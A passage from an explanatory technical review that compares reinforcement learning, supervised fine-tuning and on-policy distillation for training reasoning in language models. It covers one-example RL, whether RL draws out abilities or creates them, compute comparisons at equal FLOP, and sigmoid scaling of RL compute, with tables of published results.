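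Part of the gain didn't depend on a useful reward. The training included an entropy term, which encourages the model to vary its output, and Wang and colleagues tested this term separately on the wind problem.

| Training signal | Best MATH500 score |
|---|---|
| No training | 36.0% |
| Entropy term only | 63.4% |
| Entropy term, with a reward for the absurd answer 929725 | 64.4% |
| Reward for 12.8, without the entropy term | 71.8% |
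| Reward for 12.8, with the entropy term | 74.8% |

Encouraging varied output alone produced a gain of 27 points. Training on some of the problems may help mainly by correcting the format of the model's answers, which may also explain a large part of the gain from the full set of 1,209 problems. Training on the wind problem improved results beyond what correcting the format achieved. The gains were much smaller on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, whose average score rose from 17.5% to 19.0% with the wind problem and to 19.8% with the full set.

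The timing of the gains doesn't fit a simple count of bits either. Accuracy on the training problem approached 100% within 100 steps, after which most groups of rollouts would have had equal rewards and produced no gradient. Yet in the geometry run, the average test score rose by another 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. In the wind run, gains after step 150 depended largely on the entropy term. Some of RL's apparent speed therefore comes from removing superficial faults in a model that could already do much of the mathematics.

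### Drawing out abilities or creating them

These experiments suggest that RL mostly draws out abilities a model already has. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by comparing base models (the models before RL) with their RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts.

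RL can raise a model's score with one attempt per problem while lowering its score with many attempts. Suppose a base model has a pass rate of 20% on one problem and 1% on another, and RL changes these to 90% and 0%. The average score with one attempt rises from 10.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the average falls from 96% to 50%, because the base model almost certainly solves the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, which the trained model never solves. In one run by Yue and colleagues, the one-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while the score with 256 attempts fell.

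Lucky guesses could inflate a score based on hundreds of attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rare successes. The base model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 GSM8K problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. The pattern also held in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. The base model gave high probability to the answers its RL-trained version wrote, though the researchers checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a model trained by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's answers beat its base model at every number of attempts.

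Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) responded in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* with a method that raises the score with 256 attempts. Across five models, ordinary RL lowered this score by 0.5 points on average. Their method finds problems near the edge of what the model can solve in 256 attempts, applies SFT on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, continues with RL, and repeats the cycle three times. The score rose by 9.8 points over the base models. Of the 538 problems the base models had left unsolved, 226 became solvable, while 38 problems that had been solvable no longer were.

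The new solution methods could have come from the teacher, so the experiment doesn't show that RL alone creates abilities. Its averages also hide large differences. Ordinary RL raised Qwen3-8B's 256-attempt score on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, but lowered a Llama model's 256-attempt score on MATH500 from 73.6% to 55.4%. Some of the starting scores look too low. Even a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 got 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt. The test conditions may have kept models from showing abilities they already had, in which case some of the solutions counted as new were already within their abilities.

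In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied which choices RL changes. On 120 AIME problems, with one attempt, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 10.0% and an RL-trained version of it scored 19.3%. They then had the base model write the answers, but used the RL model's choice wherever the two models disagreed on the most likely next token. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, raised the score to 18.4%, which recovered 90.5% of the gain from RL.

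Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the RL model does, recovered 35% of the gain. The RL model also writes "Wait" often, but forcing the base model to write it at places chosen by a fixed rule lowered the score to 4.5%. RL had evidently taught the model something about when to reconsider that a fixed rule couldn't reproduce. Even at 4%, the swaps changed the text about 240 times per answer in the successful answers to problems the base model had never solved in 16 attempts.

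With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems, the RL model 61.4%, and the combination 67.5%. The RL model's choices were therefore useful even on problems where its own lack of variety limited it. But the combination's lead over the base model could be due to chance, and Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish that RL creates new lines of reasoning.

Studies of the models' internal workings also disagree. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that RL with checkable rewards (RLVR) changes what a model outputs but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features that RL appears to build from scratch. But the features it describes respond to text such as the phrase "we can write" or the standard sentence that announces a final answer.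 These are new habits of presentation, and it isn't clear that they are new mathematical abilities.

Much longer RL could give a different result. Cai and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 study reporting that prolonged, carefully controlled RL extends what a model can solve. Yue and colleagues leave the question open, but suggest that better exploration or multi-turn interaction with an environment might also make a difference. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training (2026)* similarly argues that RL can help create abilities when developers combine it with search, interaction or new information, because these change which solutions the model can reach.

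### The first success

An experiment with a made-up task shows when RL draws out abilities a model already has and when it creates new ones. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught small models two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding 3 to the first digit. The test problems required sequences of two to four operations that used both. Some models also saw worked examples of such sequences before RL. The table gives the results for Qwen3-1.7B.

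| Supervised training before RL | One attempt, before → after RL | 64 attempts, before → after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Both operations separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| The same, plus 100 sequences | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| The same, plus 300 sequences | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |

The model in the first row could carry out each operation perfectly, but it never solved a full problem, so RL had nothing to reinforce. After training on 100 worked sequences, it occasionally succeeded, and RL then improved its score both with one attempt and with 64. By contrast, Yue and colleagues found that RL helps only when attempts are few.

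Gemma-3-1B, another of the models, also solved none of the test problems before RL, yet RL raised its score to 47.6%. Qu later found that it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each, so a handful of successes in 128,000 attempts had been enough to start the process. Strictly speaking, RL drew out something the model could already do, but a skill that appears once in tens of thousands of attempts is useless to anyone using the model, and for them RL had in effect created it. Much of the dispute is about how many attempts a model should get before critics conclude that it lacks an ability.

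### Mid-training

Mid-training matters because RL needs a first success to learn from. Millidge says its purpose is to raise the pass rate enough for RL to receive useful rewards, and to leave fewer bits for RL to supply. Ordinary web text contains few examples of a model working through a long task with tools, for instance, so developers add data that resemble the behaviour they want RL to improve.

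The effect on the training signal can be very large. Suppose each step uses 512 prompts with 8 rollouts each, and every prompt has the same pass rate. GRPO learns only from groups with both successes and failures.

| Pass rate | Useful groups per step (out of 512) |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.4 |
| 1% | 40 |
| 20% | 426 |

Raising the pass rate from 0.01% to 1% makes about a hundred times as many groups useful for the same number of rollouts. Supervised training can raise the pass rate this much because it doesn't depend on the model finding a solution by itself.

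However, a higher score before RL isn't always a better starting point. Qu cites work by Kang and colleagues (2025) in which models with better scores after SFT sometimes ended up worse after the same RL. The score with many attempts was a better predictor of performance after RL. Qu also describes experiments by Gandhi and colleagues (2025) in which models improved less under RL if they lacked habits such as checking their work and backing out of dead ends. Continued pretraining on text rich in these habits led to much larger gains.

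### How far the gains spread

If the few bits of information RL provides concern only the rewarded tasks, its gains should be concentrated there. Millidge expects a large improvement on those tasks and little change or a slight decline on everything else. In his view, pretraining seems to generalise further mainly because predicting varied text trains a model on an enormous number of small tasks. Such concentrated gains would make the abilities of RL-trained models uneven, which agrees with Ord's guess that a lack of information limits how broadly a model learns.

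The single-example experiments complicate this prediction. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the geometry problem, its score rose in every area of MATH500, including algebra and number theory. Its score on ARC-Easy, a set of general science questions, rose from 48.0% to 55.8%, whereas training on all 1,209 mathematics problems lowered it to 42.2%. The subject of the training problem also did not reliably predict where the model improved most. Training on a number-theory problem raised the number-theory score to 66.1%, while training on a precalculus problem raised it to 82.3%. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) also reports that RL on one carefully chosen mathematics problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology.

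These gains can spread to physics and biology even when the mathematics problems teach the model neither subject, because a habit of working step by step and stating a clear final answer helps on any test that rewards it. RL can therefore have broad effects when the behaviour it reinforces is useful across many tasks and the model already has the knowledge each task requires. However, the tests all consist of questions with short, checkable answers, so they don't show whether the gains would extend to work with quite different criteria for success.

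## Which method reaches the same score with less compute?

A direct comparison trains copies of the same model with different methods and measures how much compute each method uses to reach a given score. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) contains an influential example. The Qwen team took a small model that had already been through SFT on a stronger model's answers, then trained one copy further with RL and another with on-policy distillation. The team reported compute in GPU-hours, the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours they ran.

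| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on a teacher's answers | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| The same, then RL | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation raised the AIME 2024 score by 19.4 points in 1,800 GPU-hours, while RL raised it by 12.6 points and took about ten times as long in GPU-hours. The final scores differ by only 6.8 points, or about two of the test's 30 problems. The Qwen team also found that distillation raised the score when the model had 64 attempts per problem, which RL often lowers. But the 1,800 GPU-hours don't include training the teacher, a larger model that had gone through its own SFT and RL.

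The table doesn't show whether SFT or RL takes less compute, because the RL came on top of the SFT. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base on a teacher model's answers to 400,000 prompts, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. After the first 50,000 to 100,000 prompts, the score rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of prompts, and extending that line gives 70% at about 2 million prompts. If the line held, each further ten points would take five times as many prompts. Thinking Machines estimates that SFT on 2 million prompts would take about as much compute as Qwen's 17,920 GPU-hours of RL.

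By this estimate, SFT and RL need about the same compute to reach a score near 70%. The estimate is weak because nobody ran SFT on as many as 2 million prompts, and the RL figure comes from another team's model, with different software and a slightly different starting point.

### Changed tasks

Two models with the same score on one test can behave very differently when the task changes. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) trained models on an arithmetic card game and on finding a route through street scenes, then tested them with different rules and different images. Models trained with RL performed well under both kinds of change, while models trained with SFT mostly kept applying the rules from training. RL with a reward for the final outcome also made a model better at recognising what was in the images. However, the RL runs started from a model already trained with SFT, and RL worked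 only once SFT had made the answer format stable.

Later papers disagree about what causes this gap. *On the Generalization of SFT* attributes it to the large weight SFT puts on improbable answers, as the first section described. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, attributes it to the training data and proposes filtering the SFT examples to close the gap. The second explanation is plausible because GRPO in effect filters out prompts that the model always or never solves, while SFT keeps every example. If filtering accounts for most of the gap, developers could get much of RL's advantage by choosing SFT examples more carefully. The paper also notes that SFT on a strong teacher's answers can beat RL on reasoning in small models, though the resulting models may still generalise less well.

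Liu and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on programming problems only, then tested it on mathematics, and found that imitating a teacher improved its mathematics score more than RL did. With GRPO, the score peaked at 20.7% on one programming dataset and 24.8% on another. With on-policy distillation from a 32-billion-parameter teacher, it peaked at 33.3% and 33.9%, about as high as GRPO got by training on mathematics itself. The teacher was already good at mathematics, and the student evidently picked up some of its general way of reasoning from how it scored programming answers. So a student can do well on a new task because its teacher had already learned it, rather than because the student generalized from the old task.

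SFT can also weaken abilities a model already has. In another experiment, Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on internal company documents. Its score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 43%, but its score on following instructions fell from 85% to 45%. When 30% of the training data was chat data, the instruction-following score fell only to 79%, and on-policy distillation from the original Qwen3-8B then raised it to 83% without losing the new knowledge. Distillation alone couldn't have taught the model the documents, because the teacher hadn't been trained on them.

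### How on-policy distillation works

Each update has four steps:

1. The student writes a rollout, exactly as in RL.
2. The teacher reads the rollout in a single forward pass, which gives the probability it would have assigned to each of the student's tokens.
3. Each token gets a weight, the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
4. The student takes an ordinary RL step with these weights in place of the advantage.

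In the notation of the first section, with $\pi_T$ for the teacher, the weight of token $o_t$ is

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(o_t \mid q, o_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$$

and training minimises the average of $-\sum_t A_t$ over the student's own rollouts. This average is called the reverse KL divergence. It is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's everywhere the student goes.

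For the earlier prompt, "What is 17 × 3?", the student gives probability 0.25 to "51", 0.5 to "41" and 0.25 to "54". Suppose the teacher gives the same answers 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05.

| Token | Weight $A_t$ | Average push on the score | GRPO's push, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| "51" | +1.28 | +0.63 | +0.19 |
| "41" | −2.30 | −0.53 | −0.13 |
| "54" | −1.61 | −0.09 | −0.06 |

If all four rollouts are "41", the student learns nothing from GRPO, while distillation still lowers the score of "41". But the student can't yet learn from distillation that "51" is better than "54", because neither appeared in its rollouts. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo et al., 2026) describes two versions that avoid this problem. One compares the student and teacher over the entire vocabulary at every position, which takes a lot of memory. The other compares them only over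 the student's most probable tokens.

On long answers, the weights also show where a rollout went wrong. Thinking Machines gives the example of a question about ice cubes in a frying pan, which the student model treated as pure arithmetic without accounting for melting. The teacher heavily penalized the tokens that began the mistaken reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, because that answer followed naturally from what the student had already written.

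The method trains the student only to write what the teacher would write. It doesn't check whether an answer is right, so it is only as good as the teacher.

On-policy distillation trains the student on text it generates itself, as RL does, but gives feedback on every token, as SFT does. Comparing it with SFT from the same teacher therefore tests how much training on the student's own output helps, and comparing it with RL tests how much per-token feedback helps. The comparison with RL is less clean because the objective also changes, from producing correct answers to matching the teacher.

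### Thinking Machines' measurements

Thinking Machines used on-policy distillation to raise its model's score on AIME 2024 from 60% to 70% in about 150 steps. This took about 77,000 prompts with 4 rollouts each, or roughly 300,000 rollouts. By extrapolation, SFT would have needed another 1.6 million examples to reach the same score. The 9-fold and 30-fold savings over SFT in the first section come from this comparison. Measured in GPU-hours, the 9-fold saving is about 18-fold.

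These ratios cover only the last ten points. The starting model had already used 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP on SFT, and on-policy distillation added only 1.7 × 10²⁰. Counting the starting model's compute in both routes reduces the advantage of distillation from 9 times to about 3.4. If the teacher's compute for generating answers is included, the advantage drops from 30 times to about 4.4.

The only RL score in the experiment, 68%, is Qwen's, so the experiment doesn't compare distillation with RL. In a separate experiment that does, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL on mathematics, then used the resulting model as the teacher for a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B-Base. RL took 70 steps to reach its final score, and the fresh copy reached that score in fewer than 10. Distillation also worked with shorter rollouts and smaller batches, so Thinking Machines estimates that it used 50 to 100 times less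 compute. Because both runs started from the same base model and reached about the same score, this experiment is the better test of dense feedback. Distillation came close to the teacher's score even with a single prompt, which the student attempted 5,120 times.

Distillation reaches the same score with 50 to 100 times less compute than RL. This is a large saving, but much smaller than the difference in bits of information per rollout would imply. Thinking Machines argues that the information from distillation grows in proportion to the length of the rollout, while the information from RL does not. For rollouts of several thousand tokens, distillation should therefore provide thousands of times more information.

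In *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation*, Yao, Dou and Liu (2026) offer the explanation that the scores on different tokens are largely redundant. They collected 64 rollouts on one mathematics problem, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student on only the first part of each, from 128 tokens up to 7,168. Tokens beyond the first 1,024 added little, but the student could learn most of the same things from any part of the rollout. When they trained it on a single block of 1,024 tokens anywhere in the rollout, the gap between the student's and teacher's log-probabilities shrank by about 92% in that block and by 47% to 70% in the other blocks.

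Cutting rollouts off at random lengths, usually early, reduced the compute that distillation needed per update. On mathematics, this gave slightly higher accuracy than ordinary distillation with about 45% of the compute per update, and on programming it gave similar accuracy with about 60%.

### Equal compute

Liu and colleagues asked whether on-policy distillation outperforms GRPO with the same number of FLOP. They had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, read 406 recent papers about on-policy distillation. Of these, 70 compared GRPO with distillation from a teacher at least as large as the student. Three claimed that distillation used less compute, but none of those three measured FLOP.

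The experiments used students with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and teachers with up to 32 billion. In the main comparison, GRPO and distillation started from the same model and used the same prompts and settings, with 64 prompts per step, 8 rollouts per prompt and 200 steps. The teachers were standard Qwen3 models from outside the experiment. The mathematics score was the average over three sets of competition problems that the student hadn't trained on.

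With the 1.7-billion-parameter student, GRPO scored higher than every distillation run at every amount of compute tested, and the distillation runs used 1.4 to 4.7 times as much compute in total. Distillation with larger teachers used more compute but did not produce a better student.

To test whether the settings had favored GRPO, Liu and colleagues varied nine of them one at a time: the difficulty of the problems, the learning rate, the batch size, the formula for the divergence, whether the models reasoned at length before answering, the student's starting point, its size, the subject, and the training software. GRPO stayed ahead at matched settings. The table shows four of these tests, with compute in EFLOP (10¹⁸ FLOP).

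| Test | GRPO | Distillation from an outside teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, 4-billion student | 46.4% at 0.6 EFLOP | 36.7% at 45.7 EFLOP |
| Mathematics, 1.7-billion student, best learning rate for each | 18.9% at 7.8 EFLOP | 18.4% at 14.3 EFLOP |
| Mathematics, 4-billion student that starts at 51.0% after SFT | 57.7% within about 40 EFLOP | falls to about 36% |
| AIME 2024, 9-billion student, 40 steps with Thinking Machines' software | 54.2% | 1.3% |

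GRPO did better than distillation even on hard problems. Liu and colleagues picked out problems that the student had failed in all 32 attempts but the teacher solved more than 60% of the time, and GRPO still came out ahead on new problems of the same kind. This is surprising because distillation should have its greatest advantage where the student almost never succeeds, since GRPO then has almost no rewards to learn from.

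A likely reason is that a student that fails a problem 32 times may still solve it occasionally. Each of these training sets had 442 problems, so the student attempted each problem about 230 times over 200 steps. At a pass rate of 1%, the chance of 32 straight failures is 72%, but the chance of at least one success in 230 attempts is 90%. As in Qu's experiment with digit strings, a few successes may have been enough to get RL started.

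### Answer length and rollouts per prompt

Almost 99% of the answers from the student in the last row of the table ran into the length limit, so weak feedback can't explain its collapse to 1.3%. Liu and colleagues found that with nearly every outside teacher, the student's answers grew until it stopped finishing them. In one run, a 4-billion-parameter student wrote more than 7,000 tokens per answer by the ninth step, against a limit of 7,168. At the final test, 64% of its answers contained a repeating loop. Under GRPO, the same model wrote 1,000 to 1,500 tokens per answer for the first 55 steps and about 3,800 at the end.

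Longer answers add more compute than the teacher does. In that run, the teacher was the same size as the student, so it raised compute per token by only 20%. The extra length multiplied compute per step by about five to seven early in training.

The length limit may be part of the problem. The outside teachers' own answers averaged 12,000 to 13,000 tokens on the test problems, so a student that imitated them perfectly would often reach a 7,168-token limit before finishing an answer, and would get less training on how to finish. This can't be the whole explanation, because distillation also failed with a 16,384-token limit.

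The number of rollouts per prompt matters too. GRPO needs a group of rollouts on the same prompt but distillation doesn't, so matching the two methods at 8 rollouts per prompt puts distillation at a disadvantage. When Liu and colleagues gave distillation one rollout per prompt and eight times as many update steps, the result on mathematics reversed in distillation's favor. With an outside teacher of 8 billion parameters, the 4-billion-parameter student reached 47.7%, while the best GRPO score for that student was 38.8%.

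The reversal occurred only when the student trained on mathematics alone. On programming, distillation with one rollout per prompt still scored more than ten points below GRPO, and training on four subjects at once became unstable. In the programming runs, using one rollout per prompt improved the score when the student took more steps on smaller batches, but not when it took the same number of steps with eight times as many prompts in each. The gain seems to come more from frequent updates than from a wider range of prompts.

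The comparison also depends on whether compute is measured in FLOP or GPU-hours. For a 1.7-billion-parameter student and a 32-billion-parameter teacher, the teacher accounts for 79% of the FLOP. But *Scaling Reasoning Efficiently via Relaxed On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that in its runs the teacher took up only 8% to 22% of the time in each training step, because most of the time went to generating the student's text. A team that pays for GPU-hours can therefore reasonably prefer distillation in cases where a FLOP count favours GRPO.

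### The choice of teacher

Liu and colleagues then replaced the outside teacher with one that the student could imitate more easily. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, saved the resulting model as a checkpoint, and used it to teach a fresh copy of Qwen3-4B-Base. The table shows the compute needed to reach the checkpoint's score of 33.9%.

| Method | Training the student | Including the teacher's GRPO run |
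|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 8 rollouts per prompt | 10.1 EFLOP | 10.1 EFLOP |
| Distillation from the GRPO checkpoint, 8 rollouts | 1.62 EFLOP | 11.7 EFLOP |
| Distillation from the GRPO checkpoint, 1 rollout | 0.2 EFLOP | 10.3 EFLOP |

Distillation took 50 times less compute than GRPO, in line with Thinking Machines' figure of 50 to 100 times. Dense feedback accounts for a factor of about six when both methods use the same number of rollouts, and using one rollout instead of GRPO's eight accounts for the remaining factor of eight. The answers also stayed at a normal length. The same approach worked with an 8-billion-parameter student, with a model from a different family, and on programming, where it took 2.4 times less compute at 8 rollouts.

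These measurements agree with Thinking Machines', but the procedure doesn't help if the goal is to produce one good model. The GRPO checkpoint already has the ability, so copying it into an earlier version of the same model only uses more compute.

Outside teachers are harder to copy partly because they differ so much from the student. The weight matrices of the outside 4-billion-parameter teacher differed from the student's by an average of 162 units, compared with 1.3 units for the student's own GRPO checkpoint. The student moved less than 4 units in 200 steps of distillation from the outside teacher. Models with different weights can behave alike, so these distances are suggestive at most.

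Li and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved through RL and distilled it from a 7-billion-parameter model of the same family that scored slightly higher. The student fell back to about its pre-RL level, just as it did when the teacher was its own pre-RL version. It gained nothing from the larger teacher's higher score, and distillation overwrote what it had learned through RL. A larger model of the same family was a much better teacher if it had gone through further RL itself.

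They conclude that a teacher needs to reason similarly to the student and know something the student doesn't. Benchmark scores don't measure either of these. They recommend briefly training the student with SFT on the teacher's answers before distillation if the two models' reasoning styles differ too much.

Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested that combination in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*. They assumed that problems with checkable answers are the scarce resource, and asked whether a developer should use them for RL on the small model it wants to deploy or on a larger teacher. The small model was Qwen3-1.7B and the teacher was Qwen3-8B.

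| Training of the 1.7-billion student | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO directly on the student | 75.9% | 19.8% |
| SFT on the teacher's rollouts, then on-policy distillation, from a teacher without the extra RL | 71.5% | 15.0% |
| RL on the teacher, then SFT on its rollouts only | 76.0% | 22.4% |
| RL on the teacher, then on-policy distillation only | 77.6% | 23.0% |
| RL on the teacher, then SFT on its rollouts, then on-policy distillation | 79.3% | 25.2% |

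Without extra RL, distilling from either the original teacher or a 14-billion-parameter teacher gave worse results than plain GRPO, which matches Liu and colleagues' finding for a teacher without extra RL. Using the problems to train the teacher with RL before distillation worked better than using the same problems to train the student directly. The methods ranked in the same order for Llama models and for programming. In the table, on-policy distillation, which uses the student's own rollouts, beat SFT on the same teacher's rollouts by only 1.6 points on MATH-500, little more than the statistical uncertainty. Combining the two worked best.

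Reinforcement learning worked better on the student after distillation from the teacher. One run held back half the problems during distillation, and GRPO on those problems then raised the student's score from 75.4% to 78.5%. Further training on the problems it had already seen added only 0.3 points.

These experiments fix the number of checkable problems but not the compute. RL takes nearly five times as much compute per token on the 8-billion-parameter teacher as on the student, and distillation adds more. Sang and colleagues' approach is more sample-efficient, measured in problems, but probably less compute-efficient for anyone who wants only one small model.

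### Merging specialists

GRPO checkpoints of the student's own base model become useful teachers when there are several, each trained on a different subject. A model trained with GRPO on mathematics isn't good at programming, and vice versa. Liu and colleagues trained one specialist per subject from the same base model, then trained a fresh copy of that model by on-policy distillation, using the specialist in each prompt's subject as the teacher. They compared this with joint GRPO, which trains a single model on all subjects at once.

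For mathematics and programming, training the two specialists took 10.7 EFLOP and merging them took another 0.55. Counting all the compute, this method reached joint GRPO's score with 42.0% less. With knowledge questions and instruction-following added, the reduction was 31.6%. Joint GRPO never reached the merged model's average score with the compute it was given.

Joint training seems to suffer because the subjects interfere with each other. Mathematics needs long answers, while programming needed short ones in these experiments. When Liu and colleagues trained on both at once, programming answers became 3.6 times as long as the specialist's. Joint GRPO followed instructions better than the specialist did, though, so interference isn't always harmful.

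DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, two large models released in 2026, also merged specialists this way, but their developers didn't publish a comparison at equal compute. Liu and colleagues' result supports the practice, though only for a 4-billion-parameter model with up to four subjects.

### The cost of finding good answers

In each of these experiments, the result that took little compute depended on one that took much more. Thinking Machines describes RL as a search that uses most of its compute to try out strategies and comparatively little to adjust the model once it has found one that works. Distillation skips the search and copies only the final strategy.

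Studies that compare methods by update steps can leave out the compute used by the teacher. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a variant of on-policy distillation raised Qwen3-1.7B from 10% to above 41% on AIME 2024 in 150 updates. GRPO reached only about 25% in 150 updates and 35% in 240. But the teacher was an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been trained with 105 steps of GRPO. Assuming $10N$ FLOP per token for GRPO, $2N$ for the teacher's forward pass, and the same number and length of rollouts throughout, the student's 150 updates used as much compute as about 290 GRPO updates on the student. The teacher's RL used as much as another 490 or so. By this estimate, distillation took the equivalent of nearly 800 GRPO updates on the student, compared with 240 for the GRPO run that reached 35%.

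Whether to count the compute used to train the teacher depends on who supplied it and how many students are distilled from that teacher. In Qwen's table, distillation saved about 16,000 GPU-hours compared with RL on the same small model. If a developer spent a million GPU-hours on a teacher solely for distillation, it would need to train about 60 such students to save as much compute as the teacher used. Qwen was going to train its large models anyway and used them to teach a range of small ones, so distillation saved it compute from the first student. A company that distils from somebody else's published model benefits from the search without spending its own compute on it.

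The developer of the strongest model has no better model to copy. Merging specialists reduces the compute it needs to combine abilities, but each specialist still has to learn its abilities through RL. There are hints that a student can sometimes outperform its teacher. When Liu and colleagues distilled the GRPO checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model back into the model it came from, the student scored 51% on mathematics, compared with the teacher's 40%. They couldn't explain the gain. The distillation took 1.25 EFLOP, but it required the teacher's GRPO run first, which took 14.4 EFLOP.

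## What does more reinforcement-learning compute buy?

In pretraining, the loss falls with compute along a power law. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same fraction of the loss that remains above some floor, so progress slows smoothly and developers can forecast a large run from small ones. The pass rate in RL follows a different curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted it with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

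$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_C$ is the pass rate after $C$ GPU-hours of RL compute, and $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start. $A$ is the ceiling, the pass rate the run would approach with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. For the standard run, the fit gave a ceiling of 61%, a steepness of 1.92 and a midpoint of 2,542 GPU-hours. The table shows what these values imply.

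| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|
| 1,271 | 21% |
| 2,542 | 50% |
| 5,084 | 79% |
| 25,420 | 99% |

On this curve, a tenfold increase in compute takes the run from 10% to 90% of its total gain. After that, more compute can add only the remaining 10%, unless the developer changes the model, the data or the method.

Khatri and colleagues also fitted a power law to the first half of their largest run. It predicted a ceiling of 100%, or 74% when they left out more of the early data. The sigmoid predicted 64.5% both times, and the run was levelling off near 65%. Far beyond the sigmoid's midpoint the two formulas become the same, so the sigmoid's advantage is that it can use the earlier part of the run.

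### Forecasting a long run

The experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters learning to solve mathematics problems. Khatri and colleagues measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems held out from training. They first tried individual design choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, then combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL. They then rechecked each choice by reversing it, one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. The largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours.

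A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of that run and extrapolated to the end closely matched the later measurements. A fit to the whole run gave a ceiling of 65.5%, one percentage point above the forecast. That error is within the variation between runs, since the ceilings from three repeats of a smaller run had differed by up to 1.5 points.

The test was easier than it sounds, though. By the fitted curve, the model had made 93% of its total gain after 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% after 100,000, so doubling the compute raised its score by at most three percentage points. A forecast from well before the midpoint would be more useful to a developer, but much harder. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* points out that a short run can't reliably identify the ceiling, because the curve hasn't started to bend.

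The formula also works only while training is stable, and with a poor recipe, more RL compute can make a model worse. A recipe based on DeepSeek's GRPO became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more rollouts hit the length limit. In runs with ScaleRL's standard batch size, performance typically fell once 10% to 15% of rollouts were cut off, and it didn't recover without intervention.

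### What raises the ceiling

Some choices raised the ceiling, while others only changed how quickly a run approached it. Numerical precision had one of the largest effects in the early trials. The software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them give slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the update depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. Computing the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. The CISPO loss function, which caps the weight of a token but still trains on it, also reached a much higher ceiling than DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO.

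By contrast, changing how the loss is averaged across tokens or how advantages are normalised mainly affected efficiency. So did changing how generation is coordinated with training. Sending each updated model to the generators immediately, even in the middle of a rollout, reduced idle time.

These effects depended on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues reversed ScaleRL's choices one at a time, the ceilings all stayed within about two points of each other, even when the choice reversed was precision or the loss function. Switching to DAPO's loss mainly reduced efficiency, with a steepness of 1.77 compared with 2.01. Several of the choices probably protect against the same instabilities, so removing one does little harm while the others remain.

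Changing the scale of the run had clearer effects on the ceiling.

| Run | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | Steepness | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, standard | 2,542 | 1.92 | 61.0% |
| Rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 11,272 | 1.89 | 64.5% |
| Batches of 2,048 instead of 768 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 64.5% |
| Larger model (Llama-4 Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 71.0% |

Longer rollouts and larger batches both perform worse early in training but have a higher ceiling. After 2,542 GPU-hours, the standard run had made half of its total gain, while the run with longer rollouts had made only about 6% of its own. A developer who compared them at that point would choose the standard run, despite its lower ceiling. With smaller batches, scores on outside benchmarks also stopped improving while the pass rate on held-out training problems was still rising.

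The larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the RL compute. This comparison excludes the extra pretraining that a larger model needs.

### Model size

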